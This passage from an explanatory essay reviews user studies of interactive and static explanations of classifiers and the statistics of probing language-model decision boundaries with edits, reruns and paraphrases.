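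loss(x′) = P(x′) + Σᵢ wᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / spanᵢ

P is 0 if the prediction flips and 100 if it doesn't, so a version that doesn't flip it is almost never chosen. The rest is a distance like the one Wachter and colleagues used, except that it divides each difference by the feature's full range and multiplies it by a weight wᵢ. The larger the weight, the more a change to that feature adds to the distance.

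The three groups differed only in who set the weights. One group's weights stayed equal. For another, the system drew new random weights for every request and had a 15% chance of barring each feature from changing. The last group could set the weights with sliders and bar features themselves. Everyone could request as many new counterfactuals as they liked.

| Average per person | Fixed settings | Varied by the system | Set by the user |
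|---|---|---|---|
| Data points selected plus sets of counterfactuals requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds spent per data point | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (out of 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

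In the understanding test, participants answered questions about which features influenced F, what the classifier would predict for new data points, and which change would flip a prediction. Neither their scores nor their satisfaction differed significantly between the groups. Kölmel and colleagues had expected the system-varied group to score higher on both, because it would see varied counterfactuals without having to operate anything.

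Control did change how people explored. People with sliders were about twice as active as those with fixed settings, and they barred features in a third of the cases where they could, apparently to simplify the problem. They were also significantly more frustrated than either of the other groups. Mental demand was highest for them too, though the clear difference was between the fixed-settings group and the other two.

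With about 21 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The scores are compatible with user control lowering understanding by about 1.2 points or raising it by about 0.6. Every group also averaged more than seven points out of ten, which left limited room for improvement. The study is therefore decent evidence against a large benefit in a simple task, but it provides little evidence about small benefits.

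The experiment also equalised only the *opportunity* to get information. People with sliders looked at far more counterfactuals than those with fixed settings, but got no net benefit. Perhaps the task was so simple that a few dozen counterfactuals were enough to learn everything about it. Or the extra examples did help, but the effort of using the sliders cancelled the benefit. Sceptics offer the second explanation, but the data can't distinguish between the two.

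People with fixed settings rated their understanding of the algorithm highest. Kölmel and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands a complicated system. But people with sliders got about three-quarters of the points and rated their understanding below the middle of the scale, so they may have been the ones who misjudged themselves. In either case, the test didn't confirm the ranking given by the self-ratings.

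### Earlier comparisons disagree

The clearest gain from interaction appears in an experiment on university admissions. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people online to work out how a linear model sorted applicants to a master's programme, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". (This is not the Cheng who led the work on LLM Analyzer.) A control group saw only a list of the 15 attributes the model considered. Some of the other participants could change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision respond, while the rest could only browse a fixed set of applicants. Half of each of these two groups also saw a chart of how the attributes added up to the decision.

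The control group answered 4.6 of 12 questions correctly. The table shows how much better the others did and how much longer they took.

| What participants had | Extra correct answers | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Editing and the chart | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| Editing alone | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| The chart and fixed applicants | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Fixed applicants alone | 0.6 | 1.1 |

Overall, editing helped people answer about two more questions correctly but took them nearly five more minutes. The quiz was a good one because people had to predict decisions and the effects of changes, and three attributes had hidden names so that common sense wouldn't help. People's education and technical background had no detectable effect on how much they gained. Their trust in the model stayed the same whatever they saw.

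The sceptics' objection applies fully here. Without the chart, people who couldn't edit could learn from only 20 randomly chosen applicants. Two such applicants usually differ in many attributes, so comparing them reveals little about any one attribute. Someone who can edit can raise one test score and leave everything else the same. A fairer static page would have shown pairs of applicants who differed in only one attribute, and it might have closed much of the gap.

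Still, I don't think information explains everything. The chart showed people directly how much each attribute contributed, which is about the most useful information anyone could give them. People who had the chart but couldn't edit gained less than people who could edit but had no chart, though only by about one question.

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, found nearly the opposite pattern. In their laboratory study in Paris, 80 people advised a fictional driver on how her details had affected the price of her car insurance. On-screen cards showed how much each detail raised or lowered the price. Half the participants could also re-sort the cards and open a page of what-if prices, such as what she would pay with a different car.

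Participants who could explore got 14.68 of 22 questions right, against 15.13 for those who couldn't, a difference well within chance. But they were significantly more satisfied, at 4.53 against 4.11 on a six-point scale. Half of each group also received written background, including an insurance expert's notes on why each detail matters. The background raised the score from 14.34 to 15.49, just short of statistical significance, and raised satisfaction more than exploration did. On these numbers, a few well-chosen paragraphs seem more useful than a page of what-if prices.

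The test was poorly suited to detecting a benefit from exploration, though. The true-or-false statements were about whether a detail affected Marianne's price, in which direction, and whether the effect would be the same for somebody else. Participants answered with the interface open, so they could read many of the answers off the basic cards. Nobody had to predict a new price after a change, which was the one thing the what-if page could have taught. Bove and colleagues had also computed the prices in advance, so participants could explore only by choosing which ones to look at. In a later study on loans, which Kölmel and colleagues cite, Bove and other researchers found that people understood a model better after seeing several counterfactuals instead of one, which supports giving people more examples, regardless of who chooses them.

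### More information and more control, but no better decisions

A tool can teach people about a model without helping them make decisions. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested people's decisions in three tasks, with 1,296 participants in each. In the first two, participants used criminal defendants' records to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release (one task) or reoffend within two years (the other). In the third, they read a short biography and picked the person's profession from five options.

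With static help, participants saw a linear model's prediction and coloured highlights on the features behind it. With interactive help, they could also change a defendant's details, or delete words from a biography, and see the new prediction. The interactive version also included a table of the numerical weights, so it gave people more information as well as more control.

Interactive explanations did not improve accuracy in any of the tasks or make people less likely to go along with the model when it was wrong. People found them more useful in both crime tasks, but not for the biographies. Participants who used them took 12 minutes, compared with seven for everyone else, but the second group included people who had received no help.

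This large study has a firm result, but it supports the sceptics' conclusion better than their explanation. If interactive tools owed their success to extra information, this one should have succeeded. The crime tasks may have been a poor test of the tool, because the model was right only about two-thirds of the time on familiar kinds of defendant and was barely better than chance on defendants younger than any in its training data. Even someone who understood such a model thoroughly would learn little from it about the defendant. Low accuracy explains the biography result less well, since the model was right 84% of the time on familiar cases, compared with 64% for people working alone. Seeing the model's predictions helped people with the biographies, but letting them delete words added no measurable benefit.

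Liu and colleagues also asked participants in the crime tasks which three features had most influenced their own decisions. In the task about release before trial, people who had used interactive explanations were less likely to name prior convictions, one of the best predictors, and more likely to name age and type of offence. In the reoffending task, people who had used them named race and sex more often. Race was correlated with the outcome in that dataset, so naming it wasn't simply an error, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. But it points to a risk, which defenders of exploration tend to overlook, that people who choose their own edits will test the things they already have opinions about.

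An earlier pilot with 15 people suggests why the sliders had so little effect. Participants either hardly touched them or played with them for a long time. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another used them on the first few examples to find the model's decision boundaries and then felt no need for them. The researchers responded by adding a demonstration video and a counter that reminded people to experiment. They also suggest that future tools should propose some counterfactuals, since people may struggle to think of good ones.

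### When the tool invents the examples

In the most recent of these comparisons, *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026), 16 computer scientists recruited through Hasselt University in Belgium studied classifiers that recognise images of handwritten digits or clothing. Every participant used two tools, with a different set of images for each.

The static tool was a map on which each dot was a real image and similar images lay close together. The interactive tool also had a map, but a second model could generate images to fill the empty spaces. The user could pick two places on the map, move a slider to morph one image into the other, such as a shirt into a pair of trousers, and see where the classifier's prediction changed.

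One task asked how an image would have to change for the classifier to put it in another class. Scores rose from 63% with the static map to 90% with the interactive one. Vanbrabant and colleagues warn that 16 people are too few to measure an effect of this size reliably. The two maps also differed in content, because the static one had no in-between images. An image halfway between two classes nearly answers the question, so the interactive map's slider showed participants part of the answer.

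Another task was to draw the boundary between two classes and explain why it lay there. Scores did not differ significantly between the static and interactive maps, although the researchers state in their design advice that people did better with the static one. The eight participants who used the static map after the interactive one were more confident in the boundaries they drew on the static map. Its clusters were tidier, while on the interactive map the classes overlapped more and a third class sometimes lay between the two. The researchers point out that tidy clusters can also make people overconfident, since the tidiness comes partly from how the program draws the map.

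The last task shows how invented examples can mislead. Participants ranked three regions, one of which contained no real images, by how much they would trust the classifier there. When the interactive tool filled the empty region with invented images that the classifier labelled confidently, nine of the 16 participants moved it up in their ranking. Five now ranked it above the region of real but ambiguous images, and four ranked it above the region where the real images all belonged to one class. This was unjustified, because the classifier's confidence about invented images is not evidence that it will be right about real ones. A user makes the same mistake by trusting a language model because it gives steady answers to sentences that nobody would write.

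### What Kölmel's sliders controlled

Defenders of exploration can fairly reply that everyone in the Kölmel study, including the group with fixed settings, could request unlimited new counterfactuals. The study compared degrees of control over the search and had no group that received only one finished explanation. It therefore can't show whether exploring is better than not exploring, or even whether the counterfactuals taught anyone anything.

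The control was also unusual because the sliders changed the weights in the distance, which define what the program counts as a small change. Nobody in any group could type in a value and see what the classifier would do with it. In the café example, this would be like letting the employee tell a program to prefer edits to the date over edits to the customer's tone, but not letting her write "No rush, but" herself. Kölmel's participants therefore never got to ask "what if this were different?" directly, which is the question people find easiest to understand, whereas people in the admissions experiment did and learned more.

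Labelling the features with letters also removed the advantage that a knowledgeable user would have had. Exploration is supposed to help because people bring guesses to it. Emma, the fictional doctor, knew which details of a urinary infection ought to count. Someone looking at A, B and C has no reason to suspect one more than another, and Kölmel and colleagues themselves say that sliders may be useful only to people with hypotheses to test. They had a sound reason for using letters, since with familiar features a prejudice that happens to be right can be mistaken for understanding.

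This reply doesn't justify every interactive tool. Liu's participants could ask direct what-if questions about features with familiar names, and they made no better decisions. But the reply does show that "control" covers several different things. Choosing an edit may well be worth the effort even when adjusting the machinery that generates edits is not. Kölmel and colleagues draw a similar lesson and recommend sensible default settings, short notes on what each control can help to test, and suggested what-if questions that lead users towards informative examples.

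### What carries over to language models

The systems in these five studies returned a label, a category or a price, mostly from short lists of features. None was a language model answering freely, and nobody had to rerun the same input 20 times to see whether a change in the output was real. Nor did any of the studies let people rewrite a text as they pleased and then test their predictions, as an experiment with hotel reviews did.

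The warning about ratings carries over best, because it concerns people more than models. In the insurance study and both crime tasks, participants liked the interactive version more or found it more useful, but they did not score higher on the objective measures. Helpful ratings from LLM Analyzer's users are therefore little evidence that they learned anything.

The attention problem is probably worse with language models, because someone investigating one has to write an evaluator, choose how many times to repeat each prompt and remember that a paraphrase alone may change the answer. But everybody already knows how to type a different sentence, and Kölmel and colleagues allow that dialogue interfaces may be less of a burden than sliders. A chat window makes editing easier than a tool with tables and filters does, but it makes careful comparison harder.

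These experiments do not show that a good static page could replace editing for language models. A few screens of counterfactuals can show most of what a classifier with five numerical features does, but no page can do the same for a prompt, because its designer would have to guess which of countless possible changes will matter. The designer might never think of a customer who is polite about an emergency, while someone who answers such messages every day might try it within minutes. Choosing the edit may therefore help more with language models than it did in any of these experiments. This is an argument rather than a finding, and Liu's results show that people working with familiar material also tend to test the suspicions they already have.

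If people learn from the examples and not from choosing them, as the sceptics argue, then reading one of CHIVE's reports should teach them as much as an afternoon of their own editing, with less frustration. A fairly simple experiment could test this. One employee edits the café owner's message for half an hour, a second reads a table of exactly those edits and their outcome rates, and a third reads a table of the same length compiled by an AI agent. All three then predict how the model will sort messages they haven't seen. If the first two do equally well, control added nothing beyond the information. If the third does best, the company should let the agent pick the edits.

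## How much a few edits can show about a decision boundary

All three employees in that experiment would learn from outcome rates, so any errors in those rates would affect what they learn. Trying a dozen or two edits may not be enough to find even roughly where the model's answer switches, although supporters of exploration assume it is. An outcome rate based on a few responses is only a rough estimate, and so few edits leave nearly all the possible changes untried.

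### False alarms from an unchanged prompt

Suppose that a prompt has a true outcome rate p, the share of yeses that an endless series of reruns would produce. The rate from n responses will typically miss p by about one standard error:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model answers yes half the time, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.22 with five responses, the number LLM Analyzer collects, and 0.09 with the 30 that CHIVE collects. Three yeses out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

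Now suppose that the employee at the shop-equipment company makes an edit that has no effect, on a message with a true rate of one half, and samples each version five times. How often will the two versions differ by at least 60 points, such as four yeses against one? Add the yeses in the first batch to the noes in the second. The total behaves like the number of heads in ten coin tosses, and the batches differ by three or more responses exactly when there are at least eight heads or at most two. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of tosses, the share that qualifies is

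(45 + 10 + 1 + 1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 = 112 / 1,024 ≈ 11%

If she makes 20 such comparisons and resamples the original message each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.109)²⁰ ≈ 90%

and she should expect about two. If she reuses one batch of the original for all 20 comparisons, the chance falls to about 66%, but the false alarms then arrive together. Should that one batch happen to come out five yeses out of five, about half of her harmless edits will seem to have a large effect.

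The noise is greatest for prompts with a true rate of one half, which are the prompts a person looks for when trying to find a boundary at one half. At a true rate of 90%, only about 1% of such comparisons mislead.

Even 20 responses per version leave much uncertain in the café example. Deleting the queue lowered the rate by ten points, which is less than one standard error of the difference (11 points), so the queue may not matter at all. A message exactly on the boundary would produce 12 or more URGENT replies a quarter of the time, so the milk frother message could be on either side. Only the "No rush, but" version, with three URGENT replies out of 20, is clearly across the boundary. To put an estimate two standard errors from the boundary, she needs about 1/d² responses, where d is the distance between the true URGENT rate and one half. A prompt with a true rate of 60% needs 100 responses,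 and one at 55% needs 400.

The easiest way to guard against false alarms is to rerun any edit that looks interesting. If she samples both versions again and keeps only the edits that show a gap of at least 60 points in the same direction, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in 20 comparisons drops from 90% to about 11%. She has to judge each edit by its second batch alone, because she picked it for its extreme first batch, and averaging the two would carry some of that luck into the result. A rerun still can't show whether the effect is peculiar to this message. For that she needs a held-out check, adding "No rush, but" to messages she hadn't looked at when she formed the idea.

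*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) offers a more formal test, which compares the shift in a model's responses after an edit with their ordinary variation. The test reports the size of the shift and a p-value, the probability of seeing a shift at least that large if the edit had no effect.

Pooling responses across variants also helps. When a user of LLM Analyzer compares 100 variants that keep a phrase with 100 that lack it, five responses per variant give each group 500 responses. The individual exceptions remain unreliable, though, and Emma, the fictional doctor, went on to read those. If GPT-3.5 had a 70% chance of naming the right drug each time it answered a variant, there would still be about a one in six chance that fewer than half of the five responses named it.

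### Phrases that matter only together

Emma's patient description had 14 segments. Each can be kept or deleted, which allows 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations before the grammar rules exclude any. Deleting each segment on its own takes 14 edits and tests none of the 91 pairs.

Skipping the pairs can hide a cause completely. In an invented example, a shop owner writes that a freezer has stopped cooling, the ice cream is melting and customers are waiting.

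| Version of the message | "URGENT" replies out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Full message | 19 |
| Without the melting ice cream | 18 |
| Without the waiting customers | 19 |
| Without either | 5 |

Suppose a message contains two phrases, and either is enough for the model to classify it as urgent. Deleting one phrase at a time won't change the answer, so anyone who tries only those edits will wrongly conclude that neither phrase matters. A model that required both phrases would be easier to identify, because the first deletion would change the answer.

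Real models also respond to combinations in ways that single edits don't reveal. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied pairs of supposedly harmless distortions, such as typos and stray quotation marks, to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Some pairs cut the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B by up to about 45%, far more than single distortions did, and the order of the distortions affected the result.

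Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, broke down the outputs of 50 open models into contributions from groups of input parts. Larger models and fine-tuned models were less sensitive to small prompt changes, largely because the contributions of small groups were steadier. If this trend continues, the remaining surprises in strong models may depend more on larger groups, which a person editing by hand is least likely to try.

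Defenders of exploration can fairly reply that people don't search at random, so 16,384 is a poor measure of how hard the employee's task is. If she knows the business, she may guess that melting stock and waiting customers are both good reasons to hurry, and delete the two together on her third attempt. But she is only likely to guess combinations that make sense to her. With Kimi's email to investors, moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect until the researchers had removed stronger motives, and few people would think of retrying an edit that had already failed.

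### Why a prompt is hard to map

When a classifier's inputs are a table of numbers, a program can draw the decision boundary. In *Decision Boundary Visualization for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Sohns, Garth and Leitte (2023) start from one record, lay a flat plane through it and colour each point by the classifier's prediction there. The boundary appears as a line, even where the data has no records. With n features, n(n − 1)/2 planes through the record vary only two features, which makes 91 planes for 14 features. Sohns and colleagues instead tilt the plane towards the directions in which similar records vary most, though they admit that it may still miss the boundary. Their method is for classifiers with a limited number of inputs.

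Such a picture needs axes, and text has no ready-made ones. The employee can build some by hand, putting "yesterday" and "last week" between "this morning" and "last month", and varying the queue from nobody to a line out of the door. She can't do the same between a card reader and a milk frother, because nothing lies halfway between them. Four times and four queue lengths make 16 messages, which show her a slice of the boundary, but only along the two axes she thought of.

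There is also no single way to measure the distance between two texts. "The café charged the customer twice" and "The customer charged the café twice" describe opposite complaints, but a count of shared words puts them at distance zero because they contain the same words. Researchers who study rewording want sentences that differ in words but agree in meaning. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, therefore checked wording and meaning separately. They discarded any rewording that shared more than 80% of its words with the original, then had language models judge whether the rest still meant the same thing. Human annotators agreed with the outcome on 97–98% of the pairs they examined.

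Embeddings represent each text as a list of numbers, which gives a distance between any two texts. That distance is useful only if it reflects how similar people find the texts, and *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* has to assume that it does.

### Inputs that nobody would send

Most of those 16,384 combinations are fragments, and only 9% keep ten or more of the 14 segments. Cheng and colleagues warn that deleting arbitrary words often produces text unlike the model's usual input, which can make the resulting explanation invalid. Their grammar rules exclude many ungrammatical sentences but still allow sentences with almost no detail. For example, "A woman presents", followed by an exam question about antibiotics, is grammatical, but no doctor would send it. If the model answers it wrongly, the cause may be the unusual prompt rather than the absence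 of any particular symptom.

Deleting a fact also changes the question being tested. A pregnant patient is at some stage of pregnancy whether or not the prompt mentions it, so removing "at 22 weeks gestation" shows how the model responds when the stage is not given. Changing 22 to 38 shows how it responds to a different stage. For most what-if questions about facts, replacement is the better edit.

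Romanou and colleagues measured how much odd-looking text lowers the accuracy of two leading models of 2025. The table gives the drop from the most damaging change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice exams.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing, missing small words | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Stray characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
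| Added personas, emotional phrases and the like | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Of the altered questions that were checked, 99.8% still contained everything needed to answer them. So deleting words can change an answer even when those words carried no useful information. The figures probably overstate the effect somewhat, because each is the worst result of its type and comes from single runs. Odd inputs can still be relevant, because customers do write messages like "card reader dead, queue, pls call", and a company that receives such messages should test them.

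### How much harmless rewording changes answers

Yang and colleagues' advice to compare every edit with a paraphrase still matters for current models, because rewording a question can switch individual answers even when average accuracy barely changes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models up to GPT-4.1 on factual and mathematical questions, with settings meant to remove randomness. Rewording usually changed a model's overall accuracy by no more than five points because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out, but the answers to up to 23% of the questions went from right to wrong or the other way.

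In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, the same group checked that this was more than chance. Four models answered each question in seven wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and question set, two different wordings disagreed about correctness more often than two runs of the same wording. Qwen3-8B, for instance, disagreed with itself 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. (The exception was a model that got about 1% of its questions right, so it had little to disagree about.)

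In a larger test of more than twenty models, the models sometimes got the original wording of a question right and most rewordings wrong, or the reverse. For the median model, this happened on 15% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and on 11% of the MMLU questions. Someone who starts exploring from such a prompt may spend an afternoon explaining an answer that the model rarely gives. Trying a few paraphrases before the first real edit would reveal that the answer is unusual.

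Many of the models in these tests were small or old, and newer ones seem steadier. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence before each question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Across 26 models, newer ones changed their answers less, though this trend comes from a single statistics exam. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked models whether to protect a living thing or an object first, for example a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Paraphrasing 262 such prompts produced no reliable shift in the four models tested. This result is also an average, and according to the paper it doesn't cover arbitrary rewording.

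How consistently a model answers also depends on the kind of rewording. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026), models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave consistent answers 94% to 99.7% of the time when a question was rephrased in the passive voice. They did worse with logically equivalent versions that add negatives, such as replacing "if it is raining, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on only 72% of these, but on 94.5% when it could reason before answering.

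Even modest sensitivity to paraphrasing can overturn a conclusion. Yang and colleagues reran a published discrimination audit on two Llama models, varying the race, sex or age of the person in each scenario. The largest raw effect would raise a 50% chance of a favourable decision to 73%, but none of the 14 effects they tested was significantly larger than that of a paraphrase of the same size.

Some researchers think the scoring is largely to blame. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave models the same science questions under 12 differently worded instructions. When they scored Gemma-2 by which answer option it rated most probable, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%. When another model judged Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the instructions fell from 28 points to half a point. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in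 *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found that scoring by probability also rewards a model for being familiar with the exact wording of the right option.

This explains much of the older evidence, but not all of it. When people checked answers by hand for Hua and colleagues, only 73% of the questions had the same verdict under all 12 instructions, and only 52% did on a set of very hard science questions. The average had hidden these changes because it was almost the same for every instruction.

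The employee's scoring could also mislead her. Her evaluator counts a reply as urgent only if it *begins* with URGENT, but the model might answer a polite message with a polite opening, such as "Sorry to hear that! URGENT: the card reader is down." The evaluator would score this reply as not urgent, and the phrase "No rush, but" would appear to have changed the model's judgement when it had changed only the wording of the reply. She can check for this by reading the 20 replies.

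### What a local map can support

If the replies hold up and a rerun gives the same result, she has shown that the model's answer switches between two particular messages. That justifies a closer look at polite emergencies. Her result doesn't show that politeness has this effect in general, or that her edit is the smallest that would work. To be certain an edit is the smallest, someone has to test the model on every possible input, as Mayne and colleagues did with their small tables. Some switches may offer no general lesson. Karvonen and colleagues mention stories whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna after minor rewording, and they don't expect anyone to be able to predict such changes yet.

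Edits that leave the answer unchanged support a weaker claim than edits that flip it, and only if the tester chose them fairly. Suppose a tester lists several hundred changes that real customers might make and draws 20 at random. She runs each often enough to be sure of the result, and none flips the answer. If a share s of the list would flip it, the chance of seeing no flips is (1 − s)²⁰, which drops below 5% once s passes 14%. She can be fairly confident that no more than about 14% of her list would flip the answer. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 edits with no flips. She can't make this calculation from 20 edits she thought of herself, because she may not have thought of the kinds that flip the answer.

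A map of the decision boundary also goes out of date when the model changes. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 with and without reasoning switched on. Average accuracy on MMLU fell by only three points, but across different wordings, the models became more likely to answer correctly on 25% of the questions and less likely on 32%. After an update, the employee should rerun her old edits before relying on what she learned from them.

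## Whether editing teaches people to predict and manipulate a model

An employee who has confirmed her edits with reruns still hasn't tested tomorrow's messages. If she learned from the edits how the model behaves, she should be able to predict its label for a new message, or reword the message to change the label. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct experiment on whether people who edit text learn to do either.

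### Ninety minutes with a fake-review detector

The target models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. One was a linear model, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The other was BERT, an early language model, trained further for this task. BERT was right about 89.8% of reviews and the linear model about 87.8%, whereas people manage only about 60%. Arora and colleagues chose the task partly because of this gap, since people who can't tell fake reviews from real ones can't predict the model well just by judging the reviews themselves.

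The 173 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, formed seven groups of about 25, two for the linear model and five for BERT. Each person saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. For each review, the participant first guessed the model's label. The screen then showed the label and the model's confidence in it, and the participant had three minutes to flip the label by editing the review. The label and confidence updated about three seconds after each edit.

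Edits had to leave the guest's experience unchanged. Participants could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they could not invent an unfriendly staff member. Without this rule, they could have flipped the label by writing a different review.

One group for each model saw no explanations. The others saw highlighted words in the training reviews, which showed what had supposedly influenced the label. The four BERT groups with explanations saw the following:

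- LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one review, checks how BERT's output changes, and fits a small linear model to estimate how much each word mattered in that review.
- Integrated gradients move in small steps from a neutral reference input to the actual review, adding up how strongly BERT's output responds to each word along the way.
- Imitation coefficients are the word weights of a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to copy BERT's labels on about 13,700 other hotel reviews, so a word has the same weight in every review.
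- The last group saw the imitation coefficients and a global word list, which gave the 20 words that the imitation model associated most strongly with each label.

The test reviews had no highlights or word list, but participants still saw the model's label and confidence change as they edited. They could therefore have flipped a label through earlier learning, trial and error during the three minutes, or both.

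| Explanation during training | BERT's labels predicted correctly | Training reviews flipped | Test reviews flipped | Average fall in confidence at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Imitation coefficients | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Imitation coefficients and global word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

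LIME and integrated gradients did not improve people's test results. The imitation coefficients alone may have helped, but chance could also explain the difference. People who saw both the coefficients and the word list flipped about 19 percentage points more of the test reviews than the group without explanations (95% confidence interval 11 to 27), but they predicted BERT's labels no better than the other groups.

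The highlights for the linear model showed its actual weights, so they were completely accurate. They raised the share of training reviews that people flipped from 8.2% to 36.7%, but at test the group without explanations flipped 15.0% and the group with them flipped only 16.0%. People used the highlights well while they could see them but learned little that they could apply to later reviews.

### Why pushing is easier than predicting

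Even the 57.1% may owe little to knowledge of BERT. Suppose a participant ignores the model and simply judges whether each review is fake, with the usual human accuracy of 60%. If her mistakes are unrelated to BERT's, she will agree with BERT whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.60 × 0.898 + 0.40 × 0.102 ≈ 0.58

So a person who had learned nothing about BERT could have matched the control group's score.

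How could people who predicted so poorly flip nearly a third of the test reviews? The linear model makes this easiest to see. In its simplest form, its score for a review is

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xⱼ is the number of times word j appears, wⱼ is that word's weight, and b is a constant. The model labels the review fake if s is above zero. To predict the label, a person has to know whether the whole sum is positive, which depends on all the words in the review and on b. To push the score towards "fake", she only has to know one word with a positive weight. Adding word k changes the score by wₖ, whatever the rest of the review contains.

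Suppose a participant recognises three words in a review that suggest it is fake. Together they add 0.9 to the score, so she guesses "fake". The constant and the words she doesn't recognise add up to −1.4, which brings the score to −0.5, so the model labels the review genuine and her prediction is wrong. Once the screen shows the label, she knows she has to raise the score to change it. She adds another word that she knows suggests a fake, with a weight of 0.6. The score rises to 0.1 and the label changes to "fake", although she still doesn't know what most of the other words contribute.

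BERT has no fixed weight for each word, because it reads words in context. But the imitation model, a linear model that adds up all its weights, agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews, so many words must push BERT in much the same direction from one review to the next. People who had seen the 40 strongest words predicted only 55.7% of BERT's labels, because people are bad at adding up many small influences in their heads. Arora and colleagues point out that participants in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

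The editing exercise mainly taught people how to shift BERT's confidence. Participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so they saw BERT's output for about 225 inputs. But these were versions of only 30 reviews, and most reviews kept their original label throughout. The edits therefore gave people plenty of evidence about which words raised or lowered the confidence, but much less about what put a review on one side of the decision boundary. The payments also favoured flipping the label, which earned a bonus of 20 cents, against 10 cents for a correct prediction.

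Someone can predict a model's outputs well without knowing how to change them, or know how to change them without predicting them well. An employee may predict the shop-equipment company's sorter well by judging the messages herself, yet not know that "No rush, but" lowers the rate of URGENT replies. Another may know what that phrase does but be unable to predict how the model will label a message about a broken freezer. Someone trying to get fake reviews past a detector needs to know how to change its output, while the ability to predict its output is more useful to a website deciding whether to rely on it.

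### What people can carry from one review to the next

Participants used even the highlights that didn't help them. In the LIME group, the first word people replaced was among the top 20% of highlighted words 67% of the time, compared with 51% for integrated gradients and 47% for the imitation coefficients. The problem was that replacing LIME's words reduced BERT's confidence less.

Integrated gradients were better at finding words that mattered, and people who could see these highlights flipped more of the training reviews, but the benefit disappeared at test. Each highlight shows a word's influence in one review, and the next review may not contain that word. To reuse what they have seen, participants have to work out which highlights point to a general pattern. The global word list shows them this pattern directly because it contains words that tend to push BERT the same way in any hotel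 review.

People remembered the list and kept using it after it was removed. In this group, 17.1% of insertions contained a word from the list during training, and 18.2% did at test. Among deletions, the share fell from 21.2% to 17.3%. So a short list of general cues can teach people something they can use, at least for a model that reacts to individual words as strongly as this one did.

General cues can also help people predict when a model will make mistakes. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants then learned short, automatically generated descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at anticipating where the model would fail. The average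 gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

This kind of prediction avoids the adding-up problem, because a person told that the model is weak at elementary mathematics only has to recognise a mathematics question. The share of correct judgements on that subject rose from 60% to 92%. But people also applied the descriptions where they didn't fit. Correct judgements fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, so a vague or badly matched description can evidently be worse than none.

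The experiment had no group that judged the questions twice without a lesson in between, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions again. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, because online workers in a pilot had given too many careless or confused answers. None of the participants edited anything. If cues like these are useful, though, an employee who has spent an afternoon editing messages might help her colleagues more by sharing two or three tested generalisations than a table of every edit.

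### What the missing comparison would show

Arora and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether editing teaches people to predict a model, because everyone in it could edit, including the groups without explanations. The differences in the table are therefore effects of the explanations. Participants did little better than chance even after seeing hundreds of outputs, but the experiment didn't measure what they would have learned without editing. To measure that, the researchers would have needed another group that only read the training reviews and saw BERT's labels.

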